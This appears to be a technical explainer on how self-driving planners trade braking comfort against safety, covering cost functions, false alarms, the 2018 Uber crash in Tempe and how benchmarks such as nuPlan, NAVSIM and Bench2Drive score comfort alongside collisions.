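If a car at a steady speed needs to brake at 4 m/s², the jerk starts at 4 m/s² divided by 0.6 s, or 6.7 m/s³, and then fades. On its own, this curve would lengthen a stop from 50 km/h by about 7.6 m compared with immediately braking at 4 m/s². The planner therefore also needs a limit on how far the car may travel, and *Seeing Is Not Steering* includes one.

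Software between the planner and the brakes can also smooth the ride. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), such software reduced changes in the brake command by 58% and the 95th percentile of jerk by 25%. These figures include only moments when the car was moving, because a stuck car would otherwise seem perfectly smooth.

### Stops after a fault

When a sensor or computer fails, the car may have to stop even though the road is clear. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that the automated driving system in Uber's test cars could switch off suddenly after a sensor error or even a data-recording problem. An alert then prompted the safety driver to take over. A robotaxi with no driver has to stop itself.

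How gently a self-driving car can stop after a fault depends on what still works. If a car loses its forward sensors at 50 km/h, it travels 48 m without them when braking at 2 m/s², but only 24 m at 4 m/s². If a backup sensor still works, the gentler stop is better because drivers behind can react to it more easily. Backup equipment can therefore make the ride more comfortable as well as safer.

Some backup systems are designed to brake abruptly. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues describe a separate lidar and computer that can apply the brakes if the main system misses a hazard, but can only brake hard or not at all. In their simulations, the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond and about another 0.15 seconds to build towards 7.5 m/s². The resulting jerk of roughly 50 m/s³ is more than three times the highest in the Delft simulator.

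Planning software can also fail when the hardware is undamaged. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* shows a simulated car stuck at its starting point with the brakes fully on because its plan had zero length. This is annoying at a standstill, but in moving traffic the same response would be an emergency stop.

### How planners weigh comfort against other aims

Many planners compare possible plans with a cost function, a formula that adds up everything the designers want to avoid. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest total. A simple version is:

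cost = Σ [*w*<sub>risk</sub>*R* + *w*<sub>prog</sub>(1 − *v*/*v*<sub>max</sub>) + *w*<sub>acc</sub>*a*² + *w*<sub>jerk</sub>*j*²] Δ*t*

The sum covers every time step Δ*t* in the plan. *R* measures collision risk, for example by rising as the time to collision falls. The next term measures lost progress, which is zero at the desired speed *v*<sub>max</sub> and one at a standstill, while *a* and *j* are acceleration and jerk. Each weight *w* sets how much its term counts:

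- A higher *w*<sub>risk</sub> makes the car slow down sooner and leave more room, including for hazards that turn out to be harmless.
- A higher *w*<sub>prog</sub> keeps the car near its desired speed for longer, so it brakes later and harder.
- A higher *w*<sub>acc</sub> spreads braking and cornering over more time. Because the term is squared, a second at 4 m/s² costs four times as much as a second at 2 m/s².
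- A higher *w*<sub>jerk</sub> makes braking and steering build up more gradually.

An ordinary stop at a red light shows how progress and comfort compete. Suppose the car is travelling at *v*<sub>max</sub> and brakes at a constant rate *a*, and ignore risk and jerk. Braking takes *v*/*a* seconds, so the acceleration term adds *w*<sub>acc</sub>*av*. The average speed during braking is half the original speed, so the progress term adds *w*<sub>prog</sub>*v*/(2*a*). The total is lowest when:

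*a* = √(*w*<sub>prog</sub>/(2*w*<sub>acc</sub>))

If the progress weight *w*<sub>prog</sub> is 32 times the comfort weight *w*<sub>acc</sub>, the planner brakes at 4 m/s². Quadrupling the comfort weight reduces this to 2 m/s². The gentler stop from 50 km/h delays passengers by 1.7 seconds, which most would presumably accept. It doesn't make the car less safe, provided the planner detects the light early enough.

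Real cost functions have more terms, and their weights are hard to interpret. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* warns that the sizes of its weights are not directly comparable, because the terms have different scales. To measure each weight's influence, the researchers halved six of them one at a time. The planner kept its original plan in only 69% and 79% of cases for the two most influential weights, compared with over 90% for the others.

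A badly scaled comfort penalty can outweigh the other terms in a driving program's score. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), software learns to drive by earning points, and its comfort mode subtracts the square of the jerk. Driving at the speed limit earns 1.5 points, while a jerk of 5, if the units are m/s³, takes away 25. The software also loses points for collisions, and that penalty would have to be large enough for a hard emergency stop to score better than a crash.

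A more comfortable ride can also mean keeping less distance from obstacles. *Trading Off Comfort in Autonomous Vehicle Planning and Controls* (Goradia, Laws and colleagues, 2024), a patent filing, describes a comfort cost that a planner can trade against "obstacle buffers". Depending on the weights, a car could pass a cyclist slightly closer to avoid a sharper swerve. Passengers might feel the smoother movement without noticing the smaller margin.

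### Penalties and hard limits

Each term in the cost function is a penalty, so the planner can still choose a plan with high jerk if the alternatives are worse. A hard limit on jerk rules out every plan that exceeds it, regardless of the alternatives.

Penalizing harsh movements makes them rarer but can't rule them out. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues found that driving software trained in a simulator without acceleration or jerk limits learned to avoid collisions with last-second braking and steering that no passenger would accept. They argue that the resulting safety scores reflect what the simulator allows more than how well the software drives. A planner that anticipates hazards can get the same collision score as one that swerves at the last moment.

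They therefore built the comfort limits into the commands available to the software. This is difficult because the range of comfortable steering shrinks quickly as the car speeds up. If the software has a fixed menu of 91 commands and reduces those that are too strong to the limit, many become identical at high speed and it loses fine control. Their version recalculates the menu every 0.1 seconds so that all 91 commands stay different and within the limits. It kept comfort violations below 1% and navigated traffic better than the other comfort-limited versions.

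But the same limits would apply if a child ran into the road. Even limits based on the extremes of human driving are reasonable only for everyday driving, because a driver should brake harder than usual in an emergency. A car with hard comfort limits needs a way to override them.

A planner that adapts to its passenger needs similar protection. The planner in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes low speed, acceleration and predicted motion sickness. It compares pairs of trips, assumes that the passenger preferred the one with the better average emotion score, and updates the weights of these penalties to match, but it doesn't change the weight for collision risk.

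Even with that weight fixed, the planner could accept a shorter time to collision for a passenger who likes speed, because speed and risk are part of the same sum. The risk penalty is zero when the time to collision is at least five seconds and rises to a quarter of its maximum at 2.5 seconds. Mo and colleagues therefore added a separate safety supervisor, which checks the next 1.5 seconds and replaces the planner's command if it predicts a collision or a departure from the road.

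The tests used three simulated passengers, each at three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness. The average emotion score improved in seven of the nine cases, and there were no collisions. The supervisor intervened in 1.6% of control steps while the system was learning. The passengers were formulas, one of which responded only to speed, so the results show only that the planner can learn a preference from clear signals. Reading a real person's emotions during a ride would be much harder.

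### Predicting a lane change

Early prediction should reduce the conflict between safety and comfort because it gives the planner more time. Manzour and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with the simulated merge described earlier.

Their software predicts the lane change from 12 kinds of information, including the other car's sideways movement and its time to collision with the vehicles around it. It then treats that car as already in its new lane. The planner adds up 1/(time to collision) for the relevant vehicles in each lane and chooses the lane with the lowest total. A vehicle two seconds from a collision therefore counts as much as two vehicles each four seconds away.

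The reactive version ignored the merging car until it had entered the lane, so it started braking only 0.97 seconds before the collision. The predictive versions responded about 2.5 seconds earlier:

| | Reactive | Early braking | Early lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Yes | No | No |
| Peak deceleration before the time of impact | 6.4 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |
| Reduction | – | 31.5% | 91.0% |
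| Shortest time to collision | 0.015 s | 3.9 s | 1.3 s |

Changing lanes was much gentler, but it requires a free lane and increased the average sideways acceleration about tenfold, from 0.04 to 0.39 m/s². Early braking was still fairly hard, with deceleration well above the 2.85 m/s² that marks the top 1% of acceleration events in everyday driving.

These percentages come from one representative run of each version, out of three. The early lane change version drove on a three-lane road and the other two on two-lane roads, so the conditions weren't entirely comparable. The reactive version was also a weak baseline, since an attentive human driver would probably notice a car drifting towards the lane before it crossed the line.

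Most importantly, the merging car did merge. If a system predicts a merge that never happens, the car brakes at over 4 m/s² for no reason passengers can see. Manzour and colleagues don't report how often their system would make this mistake in ordinary traffic, so their results show the benefit of a correct prediction but not the harm from a wrong one.

### False alarms against missed hazards

A self-driving car can avoid some braking for false detections by waiting briefly to check them. In the simulations with false obstacles, ignoring detections that lasted less than 0.3 seconds could have prevented nearly three-quarters of the false emergency braking on motorways. At 100 km/h, the car travels 8.3 m in that time.

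Filtering can reduce false alarms. *LSRE* (2025) describes software that warns a planner about dangerous situations. In 30 minutes of simulated driving without any such situations, the software gave false warnings 8.29% of the time, or for about two and a half minutes. A filter that tracked how the warnings changed over time reduced this to 0.98%, or about 18 seconds. Because the test contained no real dangers, it couldn't show how often the filter would delay or suppress correct warnings.

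Pan, Nenchev and colleagues tested their backup braking system, which usually waits until two or three consecutive lidar scans, taken 0.1 seconds apart, indicate a hazard. In 200,000 simulated encounters with someone or something crossing the car's path, it braked in only 1.12% of cases where there would have been no collision. But it failed to brake in 24.2% of the collisions that immediate braking could have prevented.

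When the backup system did brake, it gave the command an average of 0.35 seconds before the expected impact, about as long as the brakes needed to build up. Some of those commands may therefore have come too late. The paper defends this balance on the grounds that the system is a last resort, and the main system should already have dealt with a pedestrian who had been visible for longer. That reasoning holds if the two systems rarely miss the same person, but the simulations tested only the backup.

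It is also hard to keep false alarms rare compared with real emergencies, because real emergencies are so uncommon. Suppose 100,000 people or objects come near a fleet's path, and the cars would hit 100 of them without braking. This table compares Pan, Nenchev and colleagues' error rates with those of an imaginary system that brakes more readily:

| | Brakes readily | Waits for confirmation |
|---|---|---|
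| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1.12% |
| Missed-hazard rate | 5% | 24.2% |
| Unnecessary emergency stops | 4,995 | 1,119 |
| Missed hazards | 5 | 24 |

Even with the cautious system, about 15 of every 16 emergency stops would be unnecessary. But in simulations by Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 97% of the braking for crossing hazards was justified, because almost two-thirds of the encounters would have ended in a collision without braking.

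In this example, waiting for confirmation prevents 3,876 unnecessary stops but misses 19 more hazards, or about 204 stops avoided for each additional hazard missed. Unnecessary stops are also risky, because another driver might run into the car. NHTSA's figures for Cruise imply one crash per 760 hard-braking events. At that rate, a system that brakes without waiting would cause about five more crashes but respond to 19 more hazards. The comparison is rough because Cruise's hard-braking events included appropriate stops, but it suggests that braking readily can be safer even when most of the stops are unnecessary.

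Designers still have to decide how much worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm. If they consider hitting a pedestrian 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary hard stop, the car should brake whenever the chance of a collision is above about 1 in 1,000, even though passengers would find most of those stops baffling.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with a safety driver at the wheel. Its automated driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the car never slowed down for her.

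The NTSB's final report traces this to several features of the software. The system alternately classified Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it often treated her as stationary or predicted she would continue along the next lane. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

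| Time before impact | Speed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Detected Herzberg, classified her as a vehicle |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | Classified her as a bicycle, predicted no movement |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Recognized an emergency, held back braking |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | Sounded an alert, planned a gradual slowdown |

The slight loss of speed before the alert was for a right turn the car had already planned.

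Uber had told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. In 2018, KQED reported the NTSB's preliminary finding that Uber had disabled emergency braking "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". According to the final report, if avoiding a collision required more than 7 m/s² of deceleration or 5 m/s³ of jerk, the system held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The safety driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the system did not alert her when it began.

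If the car could still avoid the collision within its limits after that second, it would brake. Otherwise it would only slow down gradually, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe. This design relied on the hazard disappearing or the safety driver acting, because waiting a second normally made a collision even harder to avoid within those limits.

In Tempe, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg when it detected the emergency, and it travelled about 19 m of that distance while the system withheld braking. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. The NTSB found that an attentive driver could have stopped in time.

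The jerk limit was a bigger restriction than it sounds. At 5 m/s³, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which was longer than it had left. If it had braked within its limits as soon as it recognized the emergency, it would still have hit her at roughly 56 km/h. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, the speed would have been just under 40 km/h. The same limits have a large effect on an emergency stop from 50 km/h:

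| Braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| 9 m/s², immediately | 10.7 m |
| 7 m/s², immediately | 13.8 m |
| 7 m/s², jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 16.2 m |
| 7 m/s², jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 22.9 m |
| 7 m/s², jerk limit of 5 m/s³, after a one-second delay | 36.8 m |

The cap on peak deceleration adds about 3 m to the stopping distance, the strict jerk limit another 9 m, and the delay nearly 14 m. Passengers and journalists would probably notice the deceleration cap first, although it adds the least distance here.

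Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car, though the NTSB doesn't report how many followed hard braking. The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a response "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. It objected that Uber had combined the delay with a policy of not braking solely to reduce the force of an impact, and had removed other protection.

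That protection included Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognized the emergency. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to get past, and in the other three it hit her at under 16 km/h. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real result could have been worse, but the simulation shows that even brief braking can prevent a collision or reduce the impact speed.

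After the crash, Uber gradually removed the one-second delay, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed the car to brake even when braking could only lessen an impact. It also made the software keep an object's previous positions when the object was reclassified. In Uber's own simulation, the new version detected Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time.

Uber reported that the changes hadn't increased false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), down from 45 mph. Stopping within a given distance from 25 mph takes less than a third of the deceleration needed from 45 mph, so fewer situations would have called for emergency braking. The result is encouraging for slow city streets but doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph.

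### When comfort and safety conflict

Changes that give the car more time usually improve both comfort and safety. Better detection, earlier predictions and larger gaps let it brake more gently and leave more room for error. Uber's improved tracking would probably have given its passengers a smoother ride too.

Comfort and safety conflict when a hazard is close and the planner can't yet determine whether it is real. Delaying the response, limiting jerk or favoring the previous plan then makes the ride smoother in a false alarm, but makes the impact worse if the hazard is real. Giving comfort more weight in the cost function can't solve this, because the same weights apply to real and false hazards until the planner can distinguish them.

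A car can also brake gently while it checks for a hazard, a middle course between full braking and none. Suppose a car at 50 km/h needs one second to confirm a hazard and can then brake at 7 m/s². If it brakes at 2 m/s² during that second, it stops after 23 m. If it waits for confirmation before braking, it is still travelling at 29 km/h after 23 m. When the alarm is false, the passengers feel one second of ordinary braking and the car slows by about 7 km/h.

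## How do planning benchmarks score comfort alongside collisions?

Most planning benchmarks treat an at-fault collision as a complete failure and give comfort a small share of the remaining points. The comfort test is usually pass or fail, with limits taken from recorded human driving, and nearly all recent planners pass it. A high comfort score therefore shows that a planner stays within the range of human driving, but not that passengers would like the ride.

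A planning benchmark is a fixed set of traffic situations with a formula for scoring how a planner handles them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare planners cheaply and repeatably before testing them on the road. The formula matters because developers train and adjust their planners to score well on it.

### Replayed and interactive tests

A benchmark can replay recorded traffic or simulate traffic that reacts to the car. nuPlan (2023), a benchmark from the self-driving company Motional, does both. It is based on over 1,300 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore, and it has three kinds of test:

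- In the open-loop test, the planner proposes a path but the car never follows it. The score depends on how closely the path matches the human driver's, and comfort isn't part of it.
- In the first closed-loop test, the simulated car goes where the planner sends it for up to 15 seconds, while other road users repeat their recorded movements.
- In the second closed-loop test, other road users react to the car.

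Replayed tests are fast and give almost the same result every time. Interactive tests can take hours for each planner, and the same planner's score can vary by about 5 points out of 100 between runs, according to Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a team at Bosch, in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*

In a replay, other drivers can't respond to the self-driving car. If it cuts in sharply, the car it cut off carries on as recorded, and the manoeuvre may look safer than it was. If the self-driving car brakes when the human driver didn't, the recorded car behind may drive into it. A benchmark that replays traffic therefore needs a rule for deciding which collisions are the planner's fault.

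### nuPlan's comfort limits

In the closed-loop tests, nuPlan compares the car's strongest movements with seven limits:

| Movement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² |
| Speeding up | 2.40 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Longitudinal jerk | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Total jerk, all directions combined | 8.37 m/s³ |
| Yaw rate | 0.95 rad/s (54 degrees per second) |
| Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² (111 degrees per second squared) |

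A car that stays within all seven scores 1 for comfort. A car that exceeds any of them, even briefly, scores 0.

Motional's developers chose these limits by examining recordings of expert drivers. They are much looser than the thresholds at which people in experiments report discomfort:

| Movement | Benchmark limit | Published threshold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² | 1.47 m/s² (top of the acceptable range in Hoberock's survey) | 2.8 |
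| Speeding up | 2.40 m/s² | 1.23 m/s² ("So-so" in the Delft simulator) | 2.0 |
| Lateral acceleration | 4.89 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² ("So-so" in the Delft simulator) | 5.0 |
| Longitudinal jerk | 4.13 m/s³ | 2.9 m/s³ (Hoberock's limit) | 1.4 |

Some of this gap is reasonable, because Hoberock's survey covered public transport, where passengers may be standing, and the Delft participants had their eyes closed. But even the General Motors staff who rated hard stops on a test track found an average of only 2.6 m/s² comfortable, and the benchmark's braking limit is more than 50% higher.

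The benchmark also allows more acceleration sideways than in braking, whereas people in the Delft experiment tolerated less acceleration sideways than forwards or backwards. On the 100 m bend described earlier, a car could travel at almost 80 km/h before reaching the benchmark's lateral limit, but even at 50 km/h its lateral acceleration would exceed the simulator's limit for "Very bad". Expert drivers evidently corner harder than the simulator passengers liked, perhaps because drivers can see the bend and choose the speed.

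The jerk limit does rule out some abrupt braking. In the earlier example of braking to a stop at 4 m/s², the car passes with a jerk of 4 m/s³ but fails with 10 m/s³.

The test depends only on the strongest moment, so a car could alternate between accelerating at 2.3 m/s² and braking at 4 m/s² for the whole 15 seconds and still pass, as long as each change took about a second and a half. The slow stop-and-go motion that makes people carsick is far below every limit.

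nuPlan's overall score is 0 if the planner is at fault in a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, leaves the road, or covers less than 20% of the distance the expert covered. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average in which comfort has a weight of 2, compared with 5 each for progress and time to collision and 4 for obeying the speed limit. The documentation is inconsistent about whether driving on the wrong side of the road also makes the score 0 or is included in the average with a weight of 5, so comfort's share of the total weight is either 2 out of 16 or 2 out of 21.

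### The NAVSIM score

NAVSIM is a simpler benchmark that tests one plan at a time. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues describe its rules in their *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*. The planner receives camera images from a moment in a recorded drive, plus lidar data if it uses them, and plans the next four seconds. Software then simulates a car following that plan, which the planner can't revise, while other road users repeat their recorded movements.

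The score for each scene is:

score = *NC* × *DAC* × (5*TTC* + 5*EP* + 2*C*)/12

The first two terms are gates, which multiply everything else:

- *NC* (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits one static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 if it hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian.
- *DAC* (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 if any corner of it leaves.

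The other three terms share 12 points:

- *TTC* is 1 if the time to collision stays above 0.9 seconds and 0 otherwise.
- *EP* (ego progress) is the distance the car covers along its route as a share of the furthest it could safely have gone, which the benchmark estimates with the planner that won the 2023 nuPlan competition.
- *C* is comfort, with the same limits as nuPlan and the same pass-or-fail result.

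If a plan is perfect except for one fault, it scores as follows:

| Fault | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fails comfort | (5 + 5 + 0)/12 | 0.83 |
| Makes 40% less progress | (5 + 3 + 2)/12 | 0.83 |
| Fails time to collision | (0 + 5 + 2)/12 | 0.58 |
| Hits a traffic cone | 0.5 × 12/12 | 0.50 |
| Hits a vehicle and is at fault | 0 × 12/12 | 0 |
| Leaves the road | 0 × 12/12 | 0 |

Failing on comfort lowers the score as much as losing 40% of the possible progress. A car that needlessly stayed still at a clear junction would score 0.58, because it would get full marks for comfort and time to collision. In nuPlan, the same car would score 0 because it made too little progress.

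The car is considered at fault if it hits something with its front, hits a stationary object, or has a side collision while in a junction or across more than one lane. It isn't at fault if a moving vehicle hits it from behind. This is sensible in a replay, because a real driver might have braked in time, but it also means that a planner isn't at fault when its unnecessary braking causes a rear-end collision.

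Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes for a hazard that doesn't exist. The deceleration builds up to 4 m/s² over one second and fades over the next, which slows the car to 36 km/h. Over four seconds, it covers 44 m instead of 56 m. If 56 m was safe, the car loses about 0.09 from its NAVSIM score for reduced progress. It passes the comfort test and scores 0.91, even if the recorded car behind runs into it. NHTSA's investigations of Zoox and Cruise were largely about this kind of crash, and a planner with the same fault could do well in NAVSIM.

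### Why nearly every planner passes

Comfort scores in NAVSIM are close to their maximum. *FPD-Drive* (2026), which introduces a planner of the same name, compares 14 planners whose overall scores range from 89.0 to 95.5 out of 100. All 14 score 99.9 or 100 for comfort, and the human driver scores 99.9.

A planner can score high on comfort even if it drives badly. Dauner and colleagues tested a baseline that keeps going straight at its current speed, using training scenes from which they had removed the easy cases. The baseline left the road in about 41% of these scenes. It scored 22.4 overall and 100 for comfort.

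The high scores probably have two causes. The limits are so close to the extremes of human driving that the human driver fails only about one scene in a thousand, and planners that learn from human driving will rarely exceed them. The test also checks only one plan at a time, so it misses jolts caused by switching between plans. The car in the earlier example, which keeps switching between planning to overtake a lorry and planning to stay behind it, could pass the comfort test with every plan it makes.

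*Code WAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists an exception, a planner called UniVLA that scores 96.7 for comfort. But failing on comfort in 3.3% of scenes lowers its overall score by at most about half a point out of 100.

### Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive is an interactive benchmark. The planner drives 220 short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 44 kinds of traffic situation in which other road users react to it. Wang and colleagues give the formula for its main result, the driving score. For each route, it starts with the percentage of the route the car completes and multiplies this by a penalty for every infraction:

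| Infraction | Multiply by |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Driving too slowly (in one version) | 0.70 |

The driving score has no term for smoothness. Two planners that complete every route without an infraction both score 100, even if one brakes sharply at every junction. The benchmark's other main metric, the success rate, is the share of routes completed without an infraction, so it doesn't measure smoothness either.

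Collisions lower the driving score but not to 0, a far lighter penalty than NAVSIM's. A car that hits a pedestrian and still finishes the route scores 50, the same as a car that drives perfectly but stops halfway.

The CARLA simulator's own rules multiply the score by 0.70 for each case of driving too slowly, while Bench2Drive's standard rules report speed separately and allow more time for each route. The planner Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 under CARLA's rules and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's, so a cautious planner can look considerably better or worse depending on which score its developers report.

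HUGSIM, another interactive benchmark, does score comfort. It generates new camera images as the car moves and, according to Chen and colleagues, checks every plan the planner issues along the way. A plan scores zero if it leads to a collision or leaves the road. Otherwise, its score depends on time to collision, worth 5 points, and comfort, worth 2. Progress counts separately, as the share of the route completed. A plan that fails only on comfort therefore scores 5/7, or 0.71, so comfort counts for more than it does in NAVSIM.

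### The Bosch study

Wang and colleagues tested whether a planner's NAVSIM score predicts how well it drives in an interactive test. They collected published results for 15 planners, eight of which had complete scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. They calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the planners in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

The two benchmarks ranked eight planners similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. They disagreed about the order of only three of the 28 possible pairs. In a separate comparison of seven planners, the older method of measuring the distance between the planned path and the human driver's gave a correlation of −0.36, which was not statistically significant.

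All eight planners scored at least 99.9 for comfort, so the comfort term could not separate them. Wang and colleagues tried a shorter formula that drops both comfort and time to collision:

shorter score = *NC* × *DAC* × *EP*

Its rank correlation with the driving score was also 0.90, again with three pairs in the wrong order. The correlation was 0.83 for the progress score alone and only 0.45 for the score for avoiding at-fault collisions, because nearly all the planners did well at avoiding them.

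The result shows which terms separate these eight planners, not whether benchmarks need a comfort term. Dropping the collision term as well, and multiplying only *DAC* by *EP*, still gave 0.90, though collisions clearly matter. Bench2Drive's driving score also leaves out smoothness, so a comfort score could closely reflect how passengers feel and still not predict the driving score.

Eight planners is also a very small sample. In two pairs of adjacent planners in the Bench2Drive ranking, the scores differ by less than 2.5 points, but a single planner's score can vary by 5 points between runs. The planners also differ in their cameras, training data and type of neural network. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend repeating the comparison as developers publish more results.

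A benchmark can favour cautious planners. SafeDrive, for example, had the best scores of the eight planners for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and it came third in NAVSIM but only fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower rank there to penalties for driving too slowly, but this is doubtful because they also say that the version of Bench2Drive they used reports speed separately. SafeDrive could still have lost points by failing to complete routes, for example if it waited too long for gaps in traffic.

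### Comfort in NAVSIM version 2

The second version of NAVSIM replaces the comfort test with two new ones. It also adds gates for driving on the wrong side of the road (*DDC*) and running a red light (*TLC*), and a term for keeping to the lane (*LK*):

score = *NC* × *DAC* × *DDC* × *TLC* × (5*TTC* + 5*EP* + 2*LK* + 2*HC* + 2*EC*)/16

History comfort (*HC*) joins the planned motion to the car's recorded motion from just before the plan begins and checks the two together. A plan that starts with a jolt can therefore fail, even if the rest is smooth.

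*EC* is extended comfort, which compares two plans made half a second apart. For the period that both plans cover, the benchmark calculates the typical (root-mean-square) difference between them in four quantities. The planner passes if all four are within these limits, which Chen and colleagues list:

| Difference between the two plans | Limit |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | 0.7 m/s² |
| Jerk | 0.5 m/s³ |
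| Yaw rate | 0.1 rad/s |
| Yaw acceleration | 0.1 rad/s² |

*FPD-Drive* instead describes the test as joining the two plans and applying ordinary comfort limits to the result. Chen and colleagues' description is probably more reliable because they give an explicit formula.

An otherwise perfect plan scores 0.88 if it fails one comfort test and 0.75 if it fails both. Comfort is now worth 4 points out of 16, up from 2 out of 12. If a scene has no suitable earlier plan for comparison, the benchmark leaves out extended comfort and divides by 14.

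Extended comfort measures consistency between successive plans, which is related to comfort but not the same. A planner that intends to brake steadily at 2 m/s² and half a second later decides on 3 m/s² fails because the plans differ by 1 m/s², although most passengers would hardly object to the change. A planner that intends to brake at 6 m/s² both times passes extended comfort but fails history comfort.

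A planner should also sometimes change its plan sharply, such as when a pedestrian steps out after the first plan is made. It would lose 2 points for the change, but it would lose all 16 for hitting the pedestrian, so braking still scores higher.

### Do the newer terms separate planners?

Extended comfort separates planners well, but history comfort doesn't. This table combines results from Chen and colleagues with those in *PlanWAM*, by Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), for version 2's standard test scenes:

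| Test | Range among planners | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| History comfort | 97.3–98.4 | 98.1 |
| Extended comfort | 53.9–88.2 | 90.1 |

The human driver's extended comfort score of 90.1 is surprisingly low, since both "plans" come from the same recorded drive and should agree. But the simulated car follows the recorded path from two different starting points, which presumably produces small differences that sometimes exceed the strict limits. If so, about 90 is close to the highest score a planner can realistically reach, and the best planners score almost that high.

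The differences are larger on Navhard, a harder set of scenes. Its first stage uses recorded scenes, and its second uses artificial camera images to test whether the planner can continue from slightly different positions. In the first stage, the extended comfort scores in *FPD-Drive* range from 28.4 for the planner SimScale to 68.4 for DrivoR. Yet SimScale's overall score is slightly higher, 53.3 compared with 52.3. A 40-point difference in extended comfort changes the first-stage score by at most 5 points, and SimScale made up for it elsewhere.

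Planners can also be consistently wrong. *DriveVLA-M0* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares seven planners on Navhard. LTF, an older planner, has the best extended comfort score in the second stage and ties for the best in the first, but it has the lowest overall score, 23.1. It left the road in about 20% of scenes in the first stage and 30% in the second.

Giving a planner more plans to choose from can raise its score but make successive plans less consistent. Chen and colleagues took 64 plans from DrivoR for each Navhard scene and varied how many the planner could choose from. With one plan, the overall score was 40.0, and successive plans agreed in 45.2% of the cases they checked. With all 64, the score rose to 54.6, but agreement fell to 40.2%. With more options, the planner has more chances to switch to a slightly better plan that is inconsistent with the last one.

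Chen and colleagues then added agreement with the previous plan to the software's selection rule. With 64 plans to choose from, agreement rose to 57.8% and the overall score rose 2.1 points to 56.7. This suggests that consistency needn't come at the expense of other aims, though much of the gain in the overall score could come from extended comfort, which is part of that score, and not from safer driving.

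None of these results comes from a ride. Chen and colleagues caution that they measured agreement between plans, not the motion of a car. The tests also don't include passengers' ratings, so they don't show whether a planner that scores 88 for extended comfort feels smoother than one that scores 54.

### Should a collision outweigh everything else?

The main reason to make collisions a gate is that smooth driving shouldn't make up for a crash. Suppose NAVSIM counted collision avoidance as 5 points in the average instead of using a gate. A plan that hit another car would lose the points for collisions and time to collision, but it could still get 7 out of 17 points for progress and comfort, a score of 0.41.

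Making comfort a gate would remove developers' scoring incentive to favor an emergency stop over a collision. If a child runs into the road, the car may need to brake at 9 m/s², which fails the comfort test. Under NAVSIM's formula, a planner that stops in time can still score up to 0.83, while one that hits the child scores 0. If comfort were a gate, both would score 0.

A low weight for comfort also makes sense while comfort limits are so uncertain. The highest published jerk thresholds are several times the lowest, so a high weight would make the ranking depend on which threshold the designers chose.

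One weakness of the gate is that it works only within each scene. The final result is an average over thousands of scenes, so better comfort in other scenes can offset a crash. In the first version of NAVSIM, a crash in an otherwise perfect scene lowers that scene's score by 1 and a comfort failure lowers it by one-sixth, so six uncomfortable plans count as much as one crash. In version 2, one crash counts as much as eight failures of a single comfort test. Raising extended comfort from 54 to 88, roughly the range among current planners, therefore raises the average about as much as avoiding four crashes in every hundred scenes.

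The gate also doesn't depend on how severe a crash is. nuPlan calculates the speed lost in each at-fault collision, but its score depends only on how many collisions there were and what the car hit. A planner that brakes from 60 to 20 km/h before an unavoidable impact gets the same 0 as one that doesn't brake. Developers therefore get no credit for the kind of braking that Uber's software withheld in Tempe. Bench2Drive's penalties for hitting a pedestrian or a vehicle don't depend on speed either.

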